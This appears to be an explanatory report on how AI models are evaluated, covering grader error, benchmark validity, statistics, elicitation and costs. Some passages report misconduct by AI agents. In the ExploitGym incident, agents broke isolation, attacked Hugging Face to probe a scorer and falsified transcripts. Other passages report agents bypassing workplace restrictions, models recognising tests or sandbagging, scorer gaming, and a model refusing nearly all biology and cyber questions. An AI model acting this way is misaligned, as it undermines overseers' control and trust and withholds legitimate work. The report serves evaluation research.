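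For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark in which models write appeal judgments, four legal experts checked a model judge on 50 cases. Kappa was 0.45 for a prediction with fixed categories. On the other qualities, the rank correlation between the judge and the experts ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency of the verdict. *AppellateGen* calls a kappa of 0.45 "substantial" agreement, while *BiasTrace* (2026), which uses a judge to label behaviours in models' written reasoning, describes values from 0.30 to 0.46 as moderate, so the numbers are a better guide than the adjectives.

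*BiasTrace* also found that one judge can be good at one label and poor at another, which an average across all the labels would have hidden. Its judge agreed well with people on whether a model was overthinking or making assumptions about a group (kappa for such labels was between 0.64 and 0.84), but less well on whether the model had acknowledged a bias. The researchers dropped two labels with kappa below 0.3.

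The most favourable recent result comes from *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes in models' replies. Two of its authors labelled 150 replies, and the AI judge agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. When the researchers ran the judge again on 200 replies, 96.5% received the same classification as before. Repeatability is useful but doesn't rule out bias, because a judge that consistently favoured bullet points would also produce repeatable results.

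### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

Developers can correct a rate for a judge's errors if they know how often it makes them. Sensitivity is the share of truly bad outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it leaves alone. The flagged outputs are a mixture of real problems and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

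Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 6% of outputs as harmful. It flags 80% of the outputs that are harmful (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of those that are acceptable (its specificity). The true rate of harmful outputs is then (0.06 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9%. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 390 are harmful, and the judge flags 312 of them. It also flags 288 of the 9,610 acceptable outputs. Nearly half of its flags are false alarms because acceptable outputs far outnumber harmful ones.

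The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to model judges. In one example, a judge passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. This judge makes models with a true accuracy below 75% look better than they are, and those above 75% look worse. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a gap of 40 points would shrink to 24. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) extends this reasoning to win rates and adds that judges remain imperfect even with better instructions or training on human labels.

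To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people must grade a sample that the judge has also graded. For one set of results from the judge described above, Lee and colleagues calculate that people would need to grade about 200 examples in this sample to estimate the true accuracy within a ten-percentage-point range, however many answers the judge had graded.

Small errors in these estimates matter most when the problem is rare. In the example with 6% flagged, the true rate would be 1.3% if specificity were 0.95 and 6.3% if it were 0.99. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the new test as in the sample. If the judge is more lenient towards well-formatted replies, a developer comparing two models with different styles should check its error rates on each model's replies.

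### Refusals and dangerous abilities

Evaluators need to measure both the share of harmful requests that a model helps with (the harmful-compliance rate) and the share of harmless requests that it turns down (the over-refusal rate). They make the over-refusal test demanding by choosing harmless requests that look alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A model judge usually checks each reply against the developer's policy. The hard cases are mixed replies, such as one that begins with a refusal and then gives most of the answer.

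Over-refusal can also distort scores on other tests. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. When the model refused, a weaker one could answer instead. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers, which reflects what a customer gets, and another that counted every refusal as a failure, which reflects what Fable 5 itself delivers. Neither set measures how much biology Fable 5 knows.

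Dangerous-capability tasks try to measure a model's hazardous knowledge directly. Some have answer keys written by specialists, and others are graded by outcome, such as whether an attack on a test computer works. But every such task measures a proxy for the real harm. As CSET points out, a model's ability to supply some information does not show how easily a person could have found it elsewhere.

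### Trials with novices

A controlled trial can answer that question by comparing people with and without the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

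Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but probably rule out a very large one.

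*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that faulty planning contributed to the result. Some readers had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on manual skills that a chatbot cannot teach. The trial had credited 56 people in the AI group with getting one planning step right because they had requested the correct materials, but many had also requested incorrect ones. Judging by the materials they went on to use, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models that the researchers tried no longer made several of those mistakes.

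Trials on a computer are easier to run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy to answer written questions, and 47 people with a science or technology background to do programming tasks. This design measures how well novices can use a model's knowledge, but not whether they could do the work by hand.

### Attacks on safeguards and simulated offices

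Safeguard red teaming needs a measure that accounts for repeated attempts, since a real attacker can try again. Gray Swan's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. The estimate also depends on the attackers, because a more inventive team might find a method that works every time.

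Simulated workplaces test how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it. Evaluators build imitation office software with invented files and permissions, give the agent a routine job and put an obstacle in its way. They grade the agent's actions as well as whether it finished the job. In OpenAI's workplace test, for example, Astra looked for a way round a warning or a denied request in 19% of runs. A program can spot a forbidden action in the logs, but someone has to judge whether an unusual approach was a clever solution or a breach of the rules. Such tests are also less useful if the model recognises that the office is fake.

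### Which methods need experts

| Method | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching and code tests | All the grading | Write and check the questions, keys and tests |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Split the reply and look up each claim | Settle disputed claims and decide which errors are serious |
| Preferences and rubrics | Compare or score replies with a model judge | Write the rubric and grade a sample to measure the judge's errors |
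| Harmful compliance and over-refusal | Send the requests and grade most replies | Set the policy and decide borderline cases |
| Dangerous-capability tasks | Grade answers that have a key or attacks that either work or fail | Design the tasks and assess open-ended scientific work |
| Safeguard red teaming | Repeat and vary known attacks | Invent new kinds of attack |
| Simulated workplaces | Run the scenarios and search the logs | Design realistic situations and review doubtful conduct |
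| Trials with novices | Record what participants do | Take part, supervise and assess the results |

The hardest people to find are specialists such as virologists, experienced hackers and senior lawyers. Automation cuts the number of outputs they must read, but someone with their knowledge still has to check the automated grader. AI can also write the questions. Jackson and colleagues had an AI agent write and filter all 6,000 of their questions from authoritative sources, and people only reviewed them.

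Trials with novices are much harder to speed up. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues had worked out why the models had helped so little, developers had replaced those models several times.

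## How much testing does a claim need, and when does a score mislead?

The pharmacy chain needed 1,200 questions to support its claim that fewer than one answer in 200 was unsafe. Showing that a failure is even rarer takes far more testing. Suppose a developer gives an agent an office task 20 times and it never deletes a file it should have kept. An agent with a true failure rate of 14% would still complete 20 runs without a failure about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence, the agent's true failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

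The same calculation works for any number of trials. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives two formulas:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

clean trials needed to rule out a rate of p = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

To support a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 if the plan allows one failure. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because a developer who keeps adding trials until the figure looks right will approve too many bad systems.

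Both formulas assume the trials are independent and resemble the use the claim covers. Thirty thousand rewordings of ten requests may provide little more evidence than ten trials. Testing with only polite requests, even thirty thousand of them, provides little evidence about what an attacker could get from the model.

Some industries set much stricter targets. America's aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). To show that by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such an error. Regulators also rely on knowledge of how a system works. Flight-critical software must run the same way every time, and America's nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. AI developers have less of this kind of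 evidence.

A developer can run fewer trials by concentrating on risky situations. Suppose an agent could delete the wrong file only when two folders have similar names, which happens in 1% of its work. About 300 trials with similarly named folders and no wrong deletions would show a failure rate below 1% in that situation, and so below 1 in 10,000 overall. But the overall figure depends on the assumption that the agent never fails anywhere else, which those 300 trials do not test.

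### Error bars

Most benchmark scores are averages, and the usual measure of their uncertainty is the standard error. If the score is the share of right answers, its standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n the number of questions. A model that gets 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±3.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

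*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out these methods for language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the test's makers could have used. The margin of error then reflects how much the score might change with a different sample from that pool.

Many tests draw their questions in groups, which makes the usual margin of error too narrow. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, and that term grows when a model tends to get them right or wrong together. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent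 ones. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 maths problems in several languages, it nearly doubled the standard error.

Comparing two models is easier if both answer the same questions. Suppose model A gets 410 of 500 questions right and model B gets 390, a lead of four points. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a margin of ±5.0 points on the lead, so it could be luck. But suppose both models got the same 375 questions right and the same 75 wrong. Of the other 50, A got 35 right and B got 15. A paired comparison, which uses these question-by-question differences, gives a margin of ±2.7 points, which is smaller than A's lead. This requires no extra testing, but readers can calculate the smaller margin only if the developer publishes results for each question or the correlation between the two models' scores.

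Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. Under typical assumptions, a paired test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A benchmark of 100 questions can reliably detect only much larger differences between models.

Asking each question several times also makes the score more precise. In Miller's example, with questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. Even unlimited repeats would cut it by only two-thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions would remain. Miller warns against reducing the variance by turning down a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. This can change the score itself, in one example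 from 67% to 75%.

Few published benchmarks have followed such advice. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Average success and consistency

An agent that succeeds 60% of the time might complete the same 60% of tasks every time, or it might have a 60% chance of completing each one. The average score is the same, but a business could use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do.

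*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured how consistently AI agents complete simulated customer service tasks. The agent has a database, tools for changing it and a written policy, and a second model plays the customer. A run passes if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model tested, passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single run, but only about 25% when it had to pass the same task in all eight of eight runs.

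If every task had the same independent 61% chance of success, the score for eight runs would have been 0.61^8, or under 2%. It was much higher because the tasks varied in difficulty. Suppose the agent always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each of the rest. It would average 61% on a single run and pass all eight runs on 25% of tasks, almost entirely the easy ones. Evaluators therefore can't work out a consistency score from an average. They have to repeat the runs, and eight runs cost eight times as much as one.

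The right standard depends on the claim. A customer wants a refund handled correctly every time. A claim that a model cannot break into a network fails if the model breaks in even once in eight attempts, because an attacker only needs to succeed once.

Current models are far better than GPT-4o but still score lower when a test requires consistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but they passed an average of 86% of the families when passing meant answering all four versions correctly four times each.

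Small differences between models on single tries became large ones on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries (91.2% vs. 97.8%) and by 29.4 points on whole families (63.0% vs. 92.4%). Refusals account for 4.4 points of the larger gap, because Kelly and colleagues count a refusal of a harmless question as a failure.

Evaluators need to vary a question's wording as well as repeat it. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the rest from questions it got wrong on only some runs. But failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that the model would fail the others. In most of the families where one of the top 12 models made a mistake, it failed on one version and answered the other three correctly every time. A developer that repeated only the original question would have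 missed many of these failures.

These percentages don't estimate how often the models make mistakes in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly with pen and paper, but they weren't asked to answer 16 times in a row.

Rabanser and colleagues measure other parts of reliability too. They reword instructions, make tools fail partway through a task, and check whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Across 15 models released over two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have an excellent average.

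### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A larger test narrows a score's margin of error, but does not by itself improve construct validity, which is how well the test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

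Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78% defined the quality they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measured what they claimed to measure. The review covers published research, so it does not show how well developers design their private tests. But developers also quote public benchmark scores when they launch models, and any weakness in a benchmark's design affects those scores.

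A collection of benchmarks can also miss a subject altogether. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis that matched 194,955 public benchmark questions to the model capabilities named under the European Union's AI Act. The analysis found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their own tests on some of these subjects, but outsiders can't easily compare the results.

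*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which AI systems did well on tests but fell short in use. A widely used hospital system for detecting sepsis performed well in its maker's validation, yet it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Coding assistants that scored well on programming tests put security flaws into nearly 40% of their solutions. Systems that helped students finish an exercise often did not help them remember the material. Averages also hid unequal results. For example, an algorithm that used patients' costs as a stand-in for medical need enrolled too few Black patients.

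Mondal and Bhardwaj chose cases that illustrate the problem, and many involve older systems or ones that are not generative AI. The cases show several ways a poor product can get a good score, but not how often that happens.

Bean and colleagues recommend that test makers clearly define the quality they want to measure, sample questions that represent it, and separate it from other skills. If a reasoning test demands a strict answer format, the makers should test formatting on its own, so that a model doesn't lose reasoning marks for a misplaced bracket. Test makers can also check whether scores correlate with those on tests of similar abilities, and not with those on tests of different ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this approach to 56 benchmarks. A weakness of the approach is that two tests can agree because they share the same fault.

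The most direct remedy is to measure what happens to the people who use the system. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose recording what each group of users can do before using it, after using it, and later without its help. They illustrate this with an imaginary company of 5,000 engineers and have not yet tried it on a real one. Such studies take months, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive, as the laboratory trial with novices showed.

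### Leaked questions

A model that has seen the test questions can score well without the skill they are meant to measure. This problem, called contamination, often arises because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. More than a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks, which raises the risk of contamination.

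Answers can also leak during the test itself. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming benchmark, KernelBench, that left the correct results in the computer's memory, where an agent's code could read them. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents under shared conditions, removed one of its scaffolds for τ-bench in December 2025 after its own logs showed that the scaffold had leaked data.

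The usual remedy is to hold questions back. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions, so that others can see what the test is like, and kept the other 432 private. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a study of 17 agent benchmarks, in which seven had no held-out tasks and only five had held-out tasks that differed enough from the public ones to support the benchmark's claim. An agent meant to work on any website, for example, should be tested on websites its builders have never seen, not just on new tasks on familiar ones.

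Private questions make a score harder to check, because outsiders cannot look for mistakes in them. They also do not stay entirely private, since a tester usually has to send them to the developer's computers to get an answer. Another option is to write new questions after training, as OpenAI did when it built a hacking test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, though a test of 20 items gives only a rough score. If a model does worse on new questions than on old ones, the old ones may have leaked, or the new ones may be harder. People's scores on both sets can help show whether the new questions are harder.

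### Faulty tasks and artificial customers

Some tasks give credit for the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that did nothing on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, while the GPT-4o agent passed about 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should refuse them. The correct final database for these tasks is therefore the original one, which an agent that never replies also leaves unchanged.

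This affected later models too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores on the airline tasks of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 and 20% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 and o3 are capable models, yet both did worse than the 38% scored by an agent that did nothing. Subtracting 38 points from each score would not correct the problem, because an agent that tries to help can fail an impossible task by making a forbidden change, while one that refuses for the right reason deserves to pass.

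Yao and colleagues checked τ-bench for faults by reading 40 failed runs on the retail tasks. They found that four had failed because of errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they fixed. They also warned that a pass might not mean the agent had followed every rule. Reading failed runs cannot reveal tasks that are too easy to pass, but running an agent that does nothing can.

Problems like τ-bench's are common. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it, and seven had faults in how they judged the outcome. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted coding test, the checks missed so many faulty fixes that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

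They propose a checklist for test makers, who should confirm that each task has a solution, clear leftover data between runs, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and investigate surprising results. When they applied it to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, it removed 33 points of overestimated performance. But a checklist mostly catches the kinds of fault that someone has seen before, and checking takes a lot of skilled work. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families of questions that people could solve and threw out 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. Checking can also introduce bias, because reviewers who look hardest at the questions that models fail will find more of the faults that lower scores than of those that raise them.

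Simulated customers add another source of error. Caban cites a study that compared customers played by models with real people from four countries on τ-bench's retail tasks. Swapping one simulated customer for another changed an agent's success rate by up to nine points. The simulated customers were unusually polite and asked more questions than real ones. Testing with them understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones. Agents also served speakers of African American English less well than speakers of standard American English, a difference that a test with only the latter would miss.

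Caban argues that such losses multiply. For illustration, if a test keeps 70% of its validity after faults in the tasks, 80% of that after faults in the simulated customers, and 75% of that after faults in grading, it keeps 42% overall. Caban calls the model a heuristic. It assumes that the faults are independent, and Caban could not measure the grading part for any benchmark studied. The model is still a useful reminder that checking whether graders agree with each other does not help much if they are all grading a conversation that no real customer would have.

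Evaluators can depend less on any single simulator by using several and reporting how much the score changes. A sample of conversations with real people can then show which simulator behaves most like them. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a successor to τ-bench, has models build a whole customer-service agent from a company's records, but it still tests the finished agent on simulated customers.

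### Too little effort to get the best performance

Weak elicitation produces scores that are too low. One common cause is a low limit on tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was about to solve it.

To measure how much this matters, AISI gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far larger inference compute budgets than usual (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). It also let the models submit an unlimited number of answers, and summarised a model's earlier work when it grew too long for the context window.

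| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
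| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, models had stopped improving within the usual budget. On the first two benchmarks, the usual budget led to scores that considerably understated what models could do, although the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied a lot between models. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so a test with a fixed small budget can understate progress from one generation to the next.

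Part of the gain came from favourable conditions. A model got credit if any of its submissions was right, and in half of the runs it learned after each one whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A hacker gets such feedback, because an attack either works or doesn't, but somebody using a chatbot to answer a hard question usually doesn't, so the lower figure is closer to ordinary use.

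McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that shows how the score rises with the budget, and comparing models at the same budgets. Even a curve may not show a model's limit. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models they tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. If a curve flattens, the cause may be a poor scaffold rather than a lack of ability. Higher budgets also help some skills more than others. On Humanity's First Exam, cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 points on visual ones.

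Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, which undermines a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Generous elicitation overstates the performance customers will get, since they will not receive ten million tokens and 50 attempts. Evaluators can report scores with and without generous elicitation, as long as they say which claim each score supports.

### Models that recognise a test

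Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a particular problem for tests of what a model tends to do, because a model may behave differently when it takes a situation to be real. It can also affect tests of dangerous abilities if a model deliberately underperforms.

Suppose an agent would bypass a restriction in 10% of real cases, but it recognises 80% of simulated offices as fake and always follows the rules in those. The test would measure a rate of about 2%. Even with 10,000 runs and a margin of error of only ±0.3 percentage points, the result would be a fifth of the true rate.

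Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, and compare those runs with the rest. In the example, if the agent always mentioned its suspicions, the remaining runs would show the true rate of 10%. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The runs in which it suspects nothing may also differ in other ways, such as having simpler tasks. Developers with access to a model's internal activity can try to suppress the patterns linked to recognising a test, though this may change other behaviour too.

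More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks is closer to real work than an invented office is. But past tasks cover only the kinds of situation that have already come up, and a model may still detect that a tool's replies are simulated. Monitoring after release needs no simulation, but it finds failures only after they happen. Realism can also make a test dangerous, as AISI's hacking test with internet access showed.

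## What does a thorough evaluation cost?

Repeated runs, new questions, larger token budgets and realistic environments all improve a test, and all cost money. Part of the cost is computing, which outsiders can estimate because developers publish their prices per token. The rest goes to experts' time, building the tests, and a secure place to run them.

### Computing

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran agents 21,730 times, across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Doing each run eight times to measure how consistently the agents succeed would cost about $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

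Costs vary widely around the average. On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, the cheapest evaluation on the leaderboard cost $7.80 and the most expensive cost $2,829, because models differ in price and some scaffolds use far more tokens than others. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On a test of using websites, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

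Longer tasks cost more to evaluate. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including the experiments. Testing one agent costs about $9,500. About $8,000 pays for the agent's use of OpenAI's o1 model, and $1,320 pays for a small model to grade the work against 8,316 criteria. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, more than running the agent. Because many groups could not afford the full test, OpenAI made a version that leaves out running the code and costs about $4,200 per agent.

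More recent costs are of the same order of magnitude. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected the June 2026 costs of five agent benchmarks. One pass through all five cost about $2,700 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $3,100 with GPT-5.5 and $5,700 with a Claude model. In October, *Video2World* (2026) reported spending about $9,700 to run nine coding agents on a benchmark of 222 tasks, which involve turning videos into interactive simulations. The two most expensive models cost about $14 per task. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked second overall, cost about $6 per task.

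Those tasks are still short compared with the work the newest models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of its simulated networks, and no model managed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing software, one model used up to a billion tokens.

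The price of a billion tokens depends on what kind they are. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million of output, but only $0.50 for "cached" input, which the model has already processed. Agents reread their earlier work at every step, so much of their input can be cached. If 90% of the tokens were cached input, 8% new input and 2% output, a billion would cost $1,450, compared with $5,500 without caching.

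Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that the price of any given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between nine and 900 a year. Evaluators save little from this, because they have to test the newest models on the hardest tasks. Cottier expected thorough evaluation of new capabilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

### Experts and materials

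A score on a hard task means more if readers know how well a skilled person would do. METR's RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems with a limit of eight hours each, and experts made 71 attempts at them as a human baseline. If every attempt took the full eight hours, the experts' 568 hours would cost about $85,000 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. The graphics processors they used would add between $1,400 and $8,500, at $2.50 per processor-hour. Running an agent through the same problems once costs only $140 to $840 in processor time, plus the cost of the model. But evaluators pay for the baseline once and can compare every later model with it until the test becomes too easy.

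Some tests also need expensive materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's head, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy details of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

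OpenAI's hacking test for Astra used 20 flaws that were already public. Twenty undisclosed flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million at Canal's prices. Each would also become much less useful for testing as soon as someone published it, since later models could learn about it in training.

### Tests that wear out

A test can also lose its value through saturation, when models get too good at it. The research group Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4, its set of extremely hard mathematics problems, saturated 14 months after launch. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a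 revised version.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that Epoch AI had kept back (55%) than on those OpenAI had (25%), which suggests that leaked answers don't explain the rise in scores.

Saturation makes each year of a test's useful life more expensive. A benchmark that costs $500,000 to build works out at $100,000 a year if it lasts five years, and about $430,000 a year if it lasts 14 months. Developers can still use a saturated test to compare small, cheap models or to check that a new model has not got worse, but they can no longer use it to rank the leading models. Its replacement will probably cost more, because harder questions take experts longer to write and check, and agents need more tokens to attempt them.

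### Keeping agents inside the test

OpenAI intended to keep the agents taking the ExploitGym test in July 2026 isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible. The makers of ExploitGym had mistakenly included some software flaws that no attacker could exploit in the required way. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt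 to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

Faulty tasks usually only distort a score, but these helped start an attack on another company. The agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed, though only on a small scale. Evaluators therefore need both a secure place to run an agent and records that it cannot alter.

Investigating the incident was expensive too. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, ten times what the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent on all its runs. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze and left much of that work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

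Isolation can fail, so developers now also monitor agents while they work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about a fifth to the computing needed for the work it covers. Testing safeguards can also delay development. In mid-August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller ones. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

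Outside evaluators also have to protect themselves from ordinary criminals. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and used $600,000 of credits a developer had donated. Nobody noticed for weeks. Two months later, METR caught attackers probing its systems. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, and has increased its spending on security.

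### Ways to spend less

Evaluators can drop questions that add little information. Models often differ on only a small share of a benchmark's questions, so a well-chosen sample can rank them nearly the same way as the full set. Researchers cut MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. On HELM, a broad collection of tests from Stanford, others kept nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing.

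Agent benchmarks shrink much less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studied eight of them and found that keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The remaining tasks are still long, and their results vary from run to run.

This selection works better for ranking agents than for supporting safety claims. It discards the tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, which are the most likely to reveal a new dangerous ability. It also discards the tasks that almost every agent passed, where a rare failure might matter most.

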